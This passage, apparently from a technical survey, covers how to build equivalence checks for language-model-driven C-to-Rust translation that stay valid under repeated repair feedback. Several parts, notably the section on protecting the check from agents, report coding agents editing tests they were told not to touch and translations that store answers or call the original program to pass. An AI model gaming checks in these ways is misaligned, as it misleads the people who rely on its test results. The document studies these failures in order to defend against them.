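All 63 programs are single-threaded command-line utilities with deterministic output. Multithreaded programs would be harder to test this way because the C program's output could vary between runs. Li and colleagues left out 12 of the 69 programs in BSDCoreUtils because they were trivial, needed special privileges or equipment, or could damage the test environment, as `rmdir` might.

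The experiments also include no libraries. A command-line utility must handle any text a user types, so almost every input the discriminator invents is a fair test. A library function may rely on its callers to meet conditions that appear nowhere in its code. An opponent that ignores those conditions can report false differences, as FLOURINE's fuzzer did for ranges whose minimum exceeds their maximum. Hassnain did not re-test ACToR, so no one outside the team has published a count of the defects in its translations.

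### MatchFixAgent: semantic analysis before testing

*MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) works on single functions and so runs into the problem of unfair inputs. Given a function and its translation, in any of six language pairs, it first has a model compare them in six separate analyses, which cover order of operations, data flow, inputs and outputs, library calls, error handling, and the function's written or implied purpose. A coding agent then uses these analyses to write tests in both languages, runs them, and repairs the translation if they reveal a difference. A final agent weighs the analyses and the test results and gives a verdict.

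The analyses help MatchFixAgent find inputs that ordinary tests miss. In one Go-to-Rust translation, the Go code counts the characters in a string, but the Rust code counts its bytes. The existing tests used only plain English letters, which take one byte each, so an earlier tool had accepted the translation. MatchFixAgent tried an emoji, which is one character but four bytes.

In MatchFixAgent, a model makes the final decision, whereas ACToR uses a direct comparison. Ibrahimzada and colleagues ran MatchFixAgent on 2,219 function pairs and compared its verdicts with those of earlier tools. They reviewed a sample of 145 disagreements by hand and found MatchFixAgent right in 60.7% of them. Only two of the projects were C-to-Rust translations, a messaging library and a cryptography library. MatchFixAgent was right in 10% and 33% of the cases reviewed from these projects, respectively, but at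 most ten cases were reviewed from each.

People had written and restructured the Rust for those two projects, so some differences were deliberate. For example, MatchFixAgent rejected one function for lacking a null-pointer check that Rust's types made unnecessary. On the other benchmarks, seven of its 36 wrong verdicts came from inputs that cannot occur in normal use, and 23 came from hallucinated claims.

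MatchFixAgent fixed 134 of 265 faulty translations, compared with 49 for the earlier tools. Ibrahimzada and colleagues judged most of these repairs by the projects' own tests, so the results did not depend on tests that MatchFixAgent had generated. But the gaps in the project tests that had let the byte count through could also let through a bad repair. In the C-to-Rust messaging library, where 60 translations needed repair, MatchFixAgent fixed 11 and the earlier method fixed 10.

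### TRAIL: attacking the lessons that a translator has learned

Some translators save general lessons from past repairs and add them to later prompts. A lesson drawn from one program can be as narrow as a repair drawn from one counterexample. *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) applies the adversarial idea to these lessons. Each lesson in its system, TRAIL, states when it applies, what the Rust code should achieve, what it must preserve and what could go wrong.

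A challenger agent writes a small C program, a Rust interface and tests intended to expose a flaw in the lesson. A translator agent attempts the translation with the lesson in its prompt. If it fails because of the lesson, a third agent proposes a revision, and the translator tries the same challenge again. TRAIL accepts the revision if the second attempt passes, and repeats the process for up to five rounds. It then tests groups of related lessons together, because lessons that are sound individually can still conflict.

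One lesson was that Rust code should preserve the length of a C text buffer and the zero byte that marks the end of the text. A challenge showed that copying the whole buffer also exposed the unused zeros after the text. Under the revised lesson, any text visible to the rest of the Rust program must stop at the first zero, unless the C code treats the buffer as raw bytes.

TRAIL accepts a revised lesson if the translator passes the latest challenge on a second attempt, but that pass is weak evidence that the lesson has become more general. The challenge is now an input to the loop, so the revision may fit only that case. The translator can also pass by chance, because the models run at a setting that makes their output vary. If it would solve a challenge half the time whatever the lesson said, half of useless revisions would pass. ACToR reruns all its tests after each repair, whereas TRAIL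 repeats only the latest challenge before accepting a revision. A new challenge of the same kind would be a better test of the revision.

With GPT-5.4 mini, TRAIL produced translations that passed all the tests for 69 of the 100 projects in CRUST-Bench. That number fell to 63 without the adversarial steps and to 56 without any lessons. With two other models, the adversarial steps added 13 and five projects. The tests were not held out, because TRAIL also uses them to repair each translation.

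A transfer experiment comes closer to testing whether the lessons generalize. Wang and colleagues used the lessons learned on CRUST-Bench, unchanged, to translate 20 programs from another benchmark. Adding the lessons raised the number of programs that passed their tests from 11 to 14 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 13 to 14 with Kimi K2.5, but the number stayed at 14 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The experiment did not include lessons produced without the adversarial steps, so the gains may come from having any lessons at all rather than from those steps.

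## How to design an equivalence check that stays valid under repeated feedback

A repair loop needs failing inputs to guide the model, but the model can fit any input that the loop returns. A check can stay valid through many rounds by withholding some inputs from the model or by covering every possible input. None of the 34 translators in Hassnain's survey both reports held-out results and tests its own check on known-wrong code. The procedure below therefore combines practices that have so far appeared separately.

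### Three sets of inputs

The procedure uses a loop set, a gate set and a final set:

| Set | What the model learns | When the team draws the inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop set | Each failing input, with both outputs | Before and during repair | Guides repairs |
| Gate set | Pass or fail for the whole set | Before repair | Decides when to stop |
| Final set | Nothing | After freezing the code | Measures the result |

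The work has six steps, each of which prevents a failure that occurred in a published system or benchmark:

1. Decide which outputs count, run the C under sanitizers on every proposed input, and discard inputs with undefined behaviour. Otherwise the loop may ask the model to repair correct code, as most of the failures from VERT's fuzzer would have done.
2. Confirm that the check rejects planted bugs and accepts a faithful translation. This would have revealed that VERT's model checker never reached its comparison.
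3. Draw the loop and gate sets from the same generator, and store the gate set where no agent can read it. A table of stored answers, like the one in the SpecBench compiler, would then pass the loop set and fail the gate.
4. Let the model repair its code with full counterexamples from the loop set. When the code passes, run the gate and return only the verdict. This makes it harder for a narrow repair, such as the exemption for the year 1900, to count as a success.
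5. When the gate passes, freeze the source, record its checksum, and rebuild it on a machine without the C program. The rebuild exposes a translation that calls the original, as the first attempt at pocketpy did. The checksum prevents the mix-up in which FLOURINE's developers released 20 rejected files as successes.
6. Generate the final set and run it on both the first draft and the frozen version. Without this step, the team may have no unseen inputs left for measuring the result, as happened with Syzygy.

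The last step also measures overfitting, as long as the final set comes from the same generator as the loop set. If the team then uses these results to repair the code, the final set becomes a loop set, and the next version needs a new final set.

### How many attempts the gate can withstand

Suppose the gate contains n inputs drawn independently from a generator. A translation's failure rate is the chance that it differs from the C code on one such input. If that rate is above e, the translation agrees with the C code on a single input with probability below 1 − e, and on all n with probability below (1 − e)ⁿ.

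A loop usually tries several candidates. If it stops at the first pass and reveals only the verdict, the model always has the same information from the gate when it writes a new candidate: every earlier one failed. Its fifth candidate is whatever it would write after four failures, regardless of which inputs the gate contains. For any given loop set and any given random choices by the model, the list of up to k candidates is therefore fixed before anyone draws the gate inputs. The chance that at least one candidate on the list has a failure rate above e and still passes is at most the sum of the separate chances:

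k(1 − e)ⁿ.

Setting this to 0.05 gives e = 1 − (0.05/k)^(1/n), which is the failure rate that the gate can rule out at 95% confidence:

| Candidates tried (k) | e for a gate of 300 inputs | Inputs needed for e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 459 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 597 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 757 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 986 |

Extra attempts add few inputs because the required number grows only with the logarithm of k. The 5% is the chance, calculated before the run, that the loop will accept a translation this bad. The share of bad translations among the accepted ones can be much higher if the model rarely writes a good one.

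The count must include every candidate whose verdict could influence a later candidate, even if it came from a restart or a parallel agent. It must also include candidates from earlier runs if the developers used verdicts from those runs to adjust the prompts.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the model learns more from the gate. If the loop continues after a pass, perhaps to remove `unsafe` blocks, and the model sees every verdict, each verdict can lead to two different next candidates. Twenty attempts could then produce any of 2²⁰ − 1 candidates, and e rises from 2.0% to 5.5%. If the loop stops at the first pass but the gate reports how many of the 300 inputs failed, e rises to 31% by the same counting argument.

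A gate can also reveal more than its designers intended. If it stops at the first failure, its running time shows roughly how far it got, and a log file or crash message may contain the failing input. The gate should run every input, delete its logs and return the verdict after a fixed delay.

The formula assumes independent inputs. If a suite of 300 tests consists of 30 groups of near-copies, n is closer to 30, and e for a single candidate is 9.5% instead of 1.0%.

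### Why returning the failing inputs breaks the guarantee

Once the gate returns a failing input, the model's next candidate depends on the gate's inputs, so the list of candidates is no longer fixed in advance. A draft that fails on 2% of inputs will fail on six of 300 gate inputs on average. Suppose the gate returns one of these after each attempt and the model adds a special case for it. After about six repairs the translation passes, although its failure rate on new inputs is still close to 2%. With 20 attempts, it is almost certain to pass. If the gate returned only pass or fail, the chance that any of 20 candidates with this failure rate would pass would be at most 4.7%.

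The loop can return failing inputs without losing the guarantee if it draws a new gate set for every candidate. The new inputs do not exist when the model writes the code, so a candidate with a failure rate above e passes with probability below (1 − e)ⁿ, whatever the model has seen before. Across k candidates, the probability that any such candidate passes has the same bound as before, k(1 − e)ⁿ. This takes k × n inputs instead of n, or 6,000 for 20 candidates with 300 inputs each. After each failure, the loop can add the old gate set to the loop set.

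FLOURINE's loop resembles this, since it fuzzes each new candidate for up to five minutes. But a fuzzer's inputs are not independent draws, and they may repeat if every run starts from the same random seed.

This works for translation because the C program gives the correct output for any new input. It is less practical for Reboot's interpreters, because writing 20 held-out suites for every translation, at 10 to 20 hours per suite, would take months. When tests are this scarce, a team has to reuse them and limit what they reveal.

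### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Machine learning has the same problem when developers repeatedly check their models on one test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) with 20,000 records, half for training and half held out. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and a classifier built from the best 500 scored over 63% on each half.

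Their general result explains the factor k in the gate formula. Suppose that, for each possible record of feedback, the chance that the holdout set is misleading is at most β. If only M records are possible, the chance of being misled after seeing the feedback is at most M × β, however the analyst uses it.

Dwork and colleagues also built a procedure, Thresholdout, that gives scores instead of verdicts. It compares scores on the training and holdout sets. If they are close, it confirms the training score and reveals nothing else. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels.

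The number of questions a protected holdout set can answer grows exponentially with the set's size, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only with the square of its size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also emphasizes this limit. According to that paper, a set reused without such protection can answer only about as many questions as it has examples.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies public leaderboards for machine learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and see a score each time. Its mechanism publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, a team can improve only about 20 times, so there are relatively few possible sequences of feedback even over thousands of submissions. Blum and Hardt show that the worst-case error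 grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, compared with the square root of the number of submissions under the mechanism used by Kaggle, a competition host.

A translation project could use the Ladder to track progress when hidden tests are scarce, since a pass/fail verdict could be the same for an interpreter that passes 60% of the tests and one that passes 95%. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Running several agents in parallel with separate scores would have the same effect.

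If new inputs are cheap, drawing them is far more efficient than protecting old ones. Suppose a team wants scores for 20 candidates that are within ten percentage points of the true values at 95% confidence. The published proofs require these numbers of inputs:

| Method | What it reports | Total inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout with a budget of five | Each candidate's score | About 5.7 million |
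| Ladder with a five-point margin | The best score so far | Tens of thousands |
| New inputs for each candidate | Each candidate's score | About 6,700 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and reuse may do less harm in practice. Thresholdout worked in the experiment with a holdout set of only 10,000. Blum and Hardt ran the Ladder on submissions from a real Kaggle competition and found that little overfitting had occurred under the ordinary rules. But those competitors were trying to predict new data well, and a coding agent told to continue until every test passes may have more reason to exploit the feedback.

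### Faults that random inputs miss

Passing the gate rules out high failure rates, but a serious fault can have a very low one. Suppose a function takes a 32-bit integer and is wrong for exactly one value. A million uniform random draws include that value with probability

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02%.

If a translation is wrong for only one value of a 32-bit argument, finding that value with 95% probability would take about 13 billion uniform random draws. Testing each of the 4.3 billion possible values once would be quicker, taking about seven minutes at 100 nanoseconds per comparison. With two such arguments, testing every combination at that speed would take more than 58,000 years.

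Boundary values expose many of these faults with little effort, because programs often treat the ends of a range differently. Hassnain's scripts for command-line programs use a fixed set of files: empty, text, binary, multibyte, large, and one with items separated by null bytes. They supply the data through standard input or a named file, and also try a missing file and a directory. Empty input was enough to expose the defect in Syzygy's compressor.

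Obvious boundary values belong in the loop set. If the C code treats empty input as a special case, Rust code with a branch for empty input is correct, and the model should be given that case. The gate can contain less predictable combinations, such as an empty file with an unusual pair of flags. Neither kind counts towards n in the formula, because neither is drawn at random.

Setting separate targets for ordinary, extreme and malformed inputs also helps. If a generator produces malformed text once in 200 draws, a gate of 300 inputs would include only one or two malformed examples, and a translation that crashed on all of them could still pass. Drawing 300 malformed inputs would give that group its own limit on the failure rate.

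An agent that reads both programs and searches for differences, as ACToR's discriminator does, can find faults that random inputs and standard boundary values would miss. A new search on the frozen code would cover the repairs from the last round, which ACToR does not search. The report should list the results separately, because a search that targets weak points cannot measure a failure rate.

### Heimdall's check on all inputs

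A symbolic check can cover the single bad value in the 32-bit example without trying every value. The eBPF translator in *Heimdall* derives one set of formulas from the C program's bytecode and another from the Rust program's. Each formula covers one path through the code and gives the condition for taking it, the return value, the final contents of the program's data tables, and the events the program emits. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, then searches for an input on which the two programs produce different results. If it proves none exists, the system marks the translation verified.

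With a solver-based check that covers all inputs, the loop can safely return every counterexample to the model. If the model special-cases that input, the solver still considers all the others and will find the next difference. The model can overfit only to gaps in the check's assumptions, though repeated attempts make it more likely that a candidate passes because of one.

Heimdall's two main assumptions are that calls to the kernel's helper functions always succeed and that reading uninitialized memory always returns zero. These assumptions allow the Rust to handle errors that the C ignores, but they could also allow a translation that responds wrongly to a failed call to count as verified. The developers can switch off either assumption when they look for bugs in the C. Heimdall's formulas also treat atomic memory operations, which protect data shared between processors, like ordinary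 ones. The developers closed part of this gap by counting the atomic instructions in both programs.

They tested the check itself in several ways:

- They ran 43 kinds of bytecode instruction on 200 random inputs each and compared the results with an independent interpreter. The only disagreement came from a bug in the interpreter.
- They compared the symbolic engine with the Linux kernel on ten network programs, with 200 packets each, and found no differences.
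- They checked programs against themselves 359 times, and the check accepted every pair.
- They changed single fields in the bytecode to create 119 programs that behaved differently from the originals, and the check rejected all 119.

The check caught all 119 planted bugs, but its true miss rate for bugs of this kind could still be as high as about 2.5%. The result is weaker evidence about larger mistakes, such as a missing feature. The developers also counted a change only if the interpreter showed a difference in behaviour, which probably favours bugs that are easy to see.

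A separate experiment tested whether the whole system finds bugs in the C code. The developers wrote 34 programs, 16 with a planted bug. The system reported 13 of the bugs and raised no false alarms on the 18 correct programs. In one of the three misses, the C sent private kernel data to the user and the model's Rust did the same. The equivalence check correctly accepted this pair, so a verified translation can preserve a security hole.

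The method suits eBPF because the kernel accepts only programs with bounded loops, and most of the programs in the study are short. Even so, the check exceeded its time or memory limits on at least part of the code in six of the 115 programs. Ordinary C programs often have loops without a fixed bound and call large libraries, so a symbolic check is more realistic for selected functions than for a whole utility or interpreter.

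### Testing the check with planted bugs

Mutation analysis can test any equivalence check, whether the check runs the programs on inputs or proves a formula. The tester starts with Rust that agrees with the C, plants one bug at a time, and sees whether the check catches it.

Some changes produce no bug. Suppose a function returns 0 if x < 0, and x otherwise. Changing `<` to `<=` has no effect, because the function returns 0 for x = 0 either way. A correct check cannot reject this version, called an equivalent mutant, so it should not count against the score. Deciding whether a change is equivalent can be as hard as checking a translation, and testers often have to leave some cases undecided.

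Hassnain's harness for C2SaferRust shows how much this affects a score. It caught 20% of 1,892 planted bugs, or about 380. Hassnain could not show that 935 of the others were equivalent, and 619 of those were in code that the inputs never executed. The score depends on which bugs the calculation includes:

| Planted bugs in the calculation | Caught | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 380 | 1,892 | 20% |
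| Without those shown to be equivalent | about 380 | about 1,315 | 29% |
| Also without those in code that never ran | about 380 | about 695 | 55% |

The 29% detection rate describes the harness best because it includes bugs in code that the tests never ran. The 55% rate, which covers only bugs in code that did run, helps to decide what to fix. Running more of the code would help most, but the harness also missed nearly half of the bugs in the code it ran, so it also needs more varied inputs or a more complete comparison.

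Drafts that the loop has already rejected are more realistic test cases than small changes to operators, and they take no extra work to produce, provided that someone has confirmed that they behave differently from the C code. A tester can also add a branch that returns a wrong answer for a single input value, to see how narrow a fault the check can find.

The tester can also check that a verifier reaches its comparison by replacing the comparison with an assertion that always fails. If the verifier still reports success, it never reached that line. To check that a harness compares every output, the tester changes the printed text, the exit code and each written file in turn. The harness should reject every change. The test for C2SaferRust's `head` would have failed this check because it discarded the printed output.

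The filter for undefined behaviour needs its own test, because it can leave a check with nothing to compare. The C function `HEXAGONAL_NUMBER` from VERT's benchmark overflows for all but 65,536 of the possible 32-bit inputs, so only one input in 65,536 is valid. If a harness drew 300 uniform values and discarded the invalid ones, it would usually have none left, and any translation would pass. The harness should keep drawing until it has n valid inputs and report how many it discarded. Any limit on the failure rate then applies only to the valid inputs.

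A check that rejects everything would also catch every planted bug, so the tester has to include translations that should pass. c2rust's output often works for this, as it did for AdaTrans. The developers should run all these tests before repair begins and again after any change to the harness.

### Protecting the check from the agents

The formula for the gate depends on agents being unable to read or change the gate. A rule in the prompt is not enough, because agents in the coding benchmarks edited tests they had been told to leave alone. The operating system should make the C source, build scripts and comparison code read-only, and the gate should run on a separate machine or under another user account. Each agent should be able to change only its own files, as in ACToR.

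If an agent must be able to edit tests, as Reboot's validator must, a conventional program should compare the tests that ran with the original list. It should treat a shorter list as a failure until a person approves it.

For the rebuild in step 5, the team copies only the Rust source to a clean machine with no network connection and no access to the C program or the test files, and compiles it there. Another machine runs the C program and records the expected outputs. A translation that calls the C program or reads stored answers from a file will then fail.

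Rebuilding the program does not remove answers stored in its source, so someone also has to review the code. A simple program can flag constants that appear in both the Rust and the loop inputs but not in the C. It can also flag long tables, and branches that compare an entire input with a fixed value. *Heimdall* describes a similar tool that instead searches the Rust for patterns that bypass safe interfaces, such as handwritten links to C functions, and reports the matching rule and the code's location to the model. Its developers acknowledge that such rules catch only what their writers thought of.

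Pattern rules also flag some correct code. A rule against starting other programs would reject a correct translation of `xargs`, whose purpose is to start them. A person or a language-model judge can review the flagged lines.

### Costs and objections

Withholding counterexamples can slow repair, because the model learns that something is wrong but not what. Two studies suggest that detailed feedback is valuable. On ACToR's six utilities, Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received counterexamples through the adversarial loop, scored 98.2% on the hidden tests, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.7% without the loop. On the 57 larger utilities, Sonnet with the loop did better on 32 programs and worse on three.

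In the *Heimdall* study, coding agents translated 51 programs and stopped when they believed the Rust was equivalent. The check confirmed equivalence for only 6 to 11 programs, depending on the model. When the same agents could use Heimdall's feedback, the number rose to between 36 and 50. Part of this gain comes from compiler errors and specific instructions in the feedback, and some of the earlier failures were differences in how the programs stored their data. In FLOURINE, by contrast, asking the model again worked better than showing it a counterexample.

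The procedure mostly avoids this problem because the model still gets full counterexamples from the loop set. When the gate returns a failure, the loop can draw more inputs from the same generator until it finds one that exposes the fault. If the fault affects 1% of inputs, 300 more draws will find it with 95% probability, so the delay is a few hundred extra runs of the two programs. This does not work for handwritten suites, where a failure may depend on a feature that no loop test uses.

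A bare pass-or-fail verdict also hides progress. Wang and colleagues report that in one stage of the mujs translation, the number of passing tests rose from 122 to 129, 143, 150 and finally all 168. Reboot's manager uses such counts to judge whether an agent is making progress or stuck, which it could not do if every attempt returned only "fail". The counts should therefore come from the loop set, and the gate should run only after that set passes.

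An error in the gate is harder to correct than one in the loop set, because the agent cannot see the test to dispute it. If used as a gate, the 13 faulty suites in CRUST-Bench would have blocked a correct translation indefinitely. The team should limit the number of attempts, after which a person reads the gate tests and examines the failures. Whatever the person finds, the model may learn about those inputs, so the team should move them to the loop set and draw a new gate.

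Small functions need little extra computing. At ten seconds per build and run, testing 1,892 planted bugs would take a little over five hours on one processor. *Heimdall* reports an average of $3.04 and 17.7 minutes for each verified program, including the translation. Large programs take more work, mainly because people have to write varied tests and read the source. A team that cannot do every step could begin with the planted bugs, since a faulty check makes the results from all three sets unreliable.
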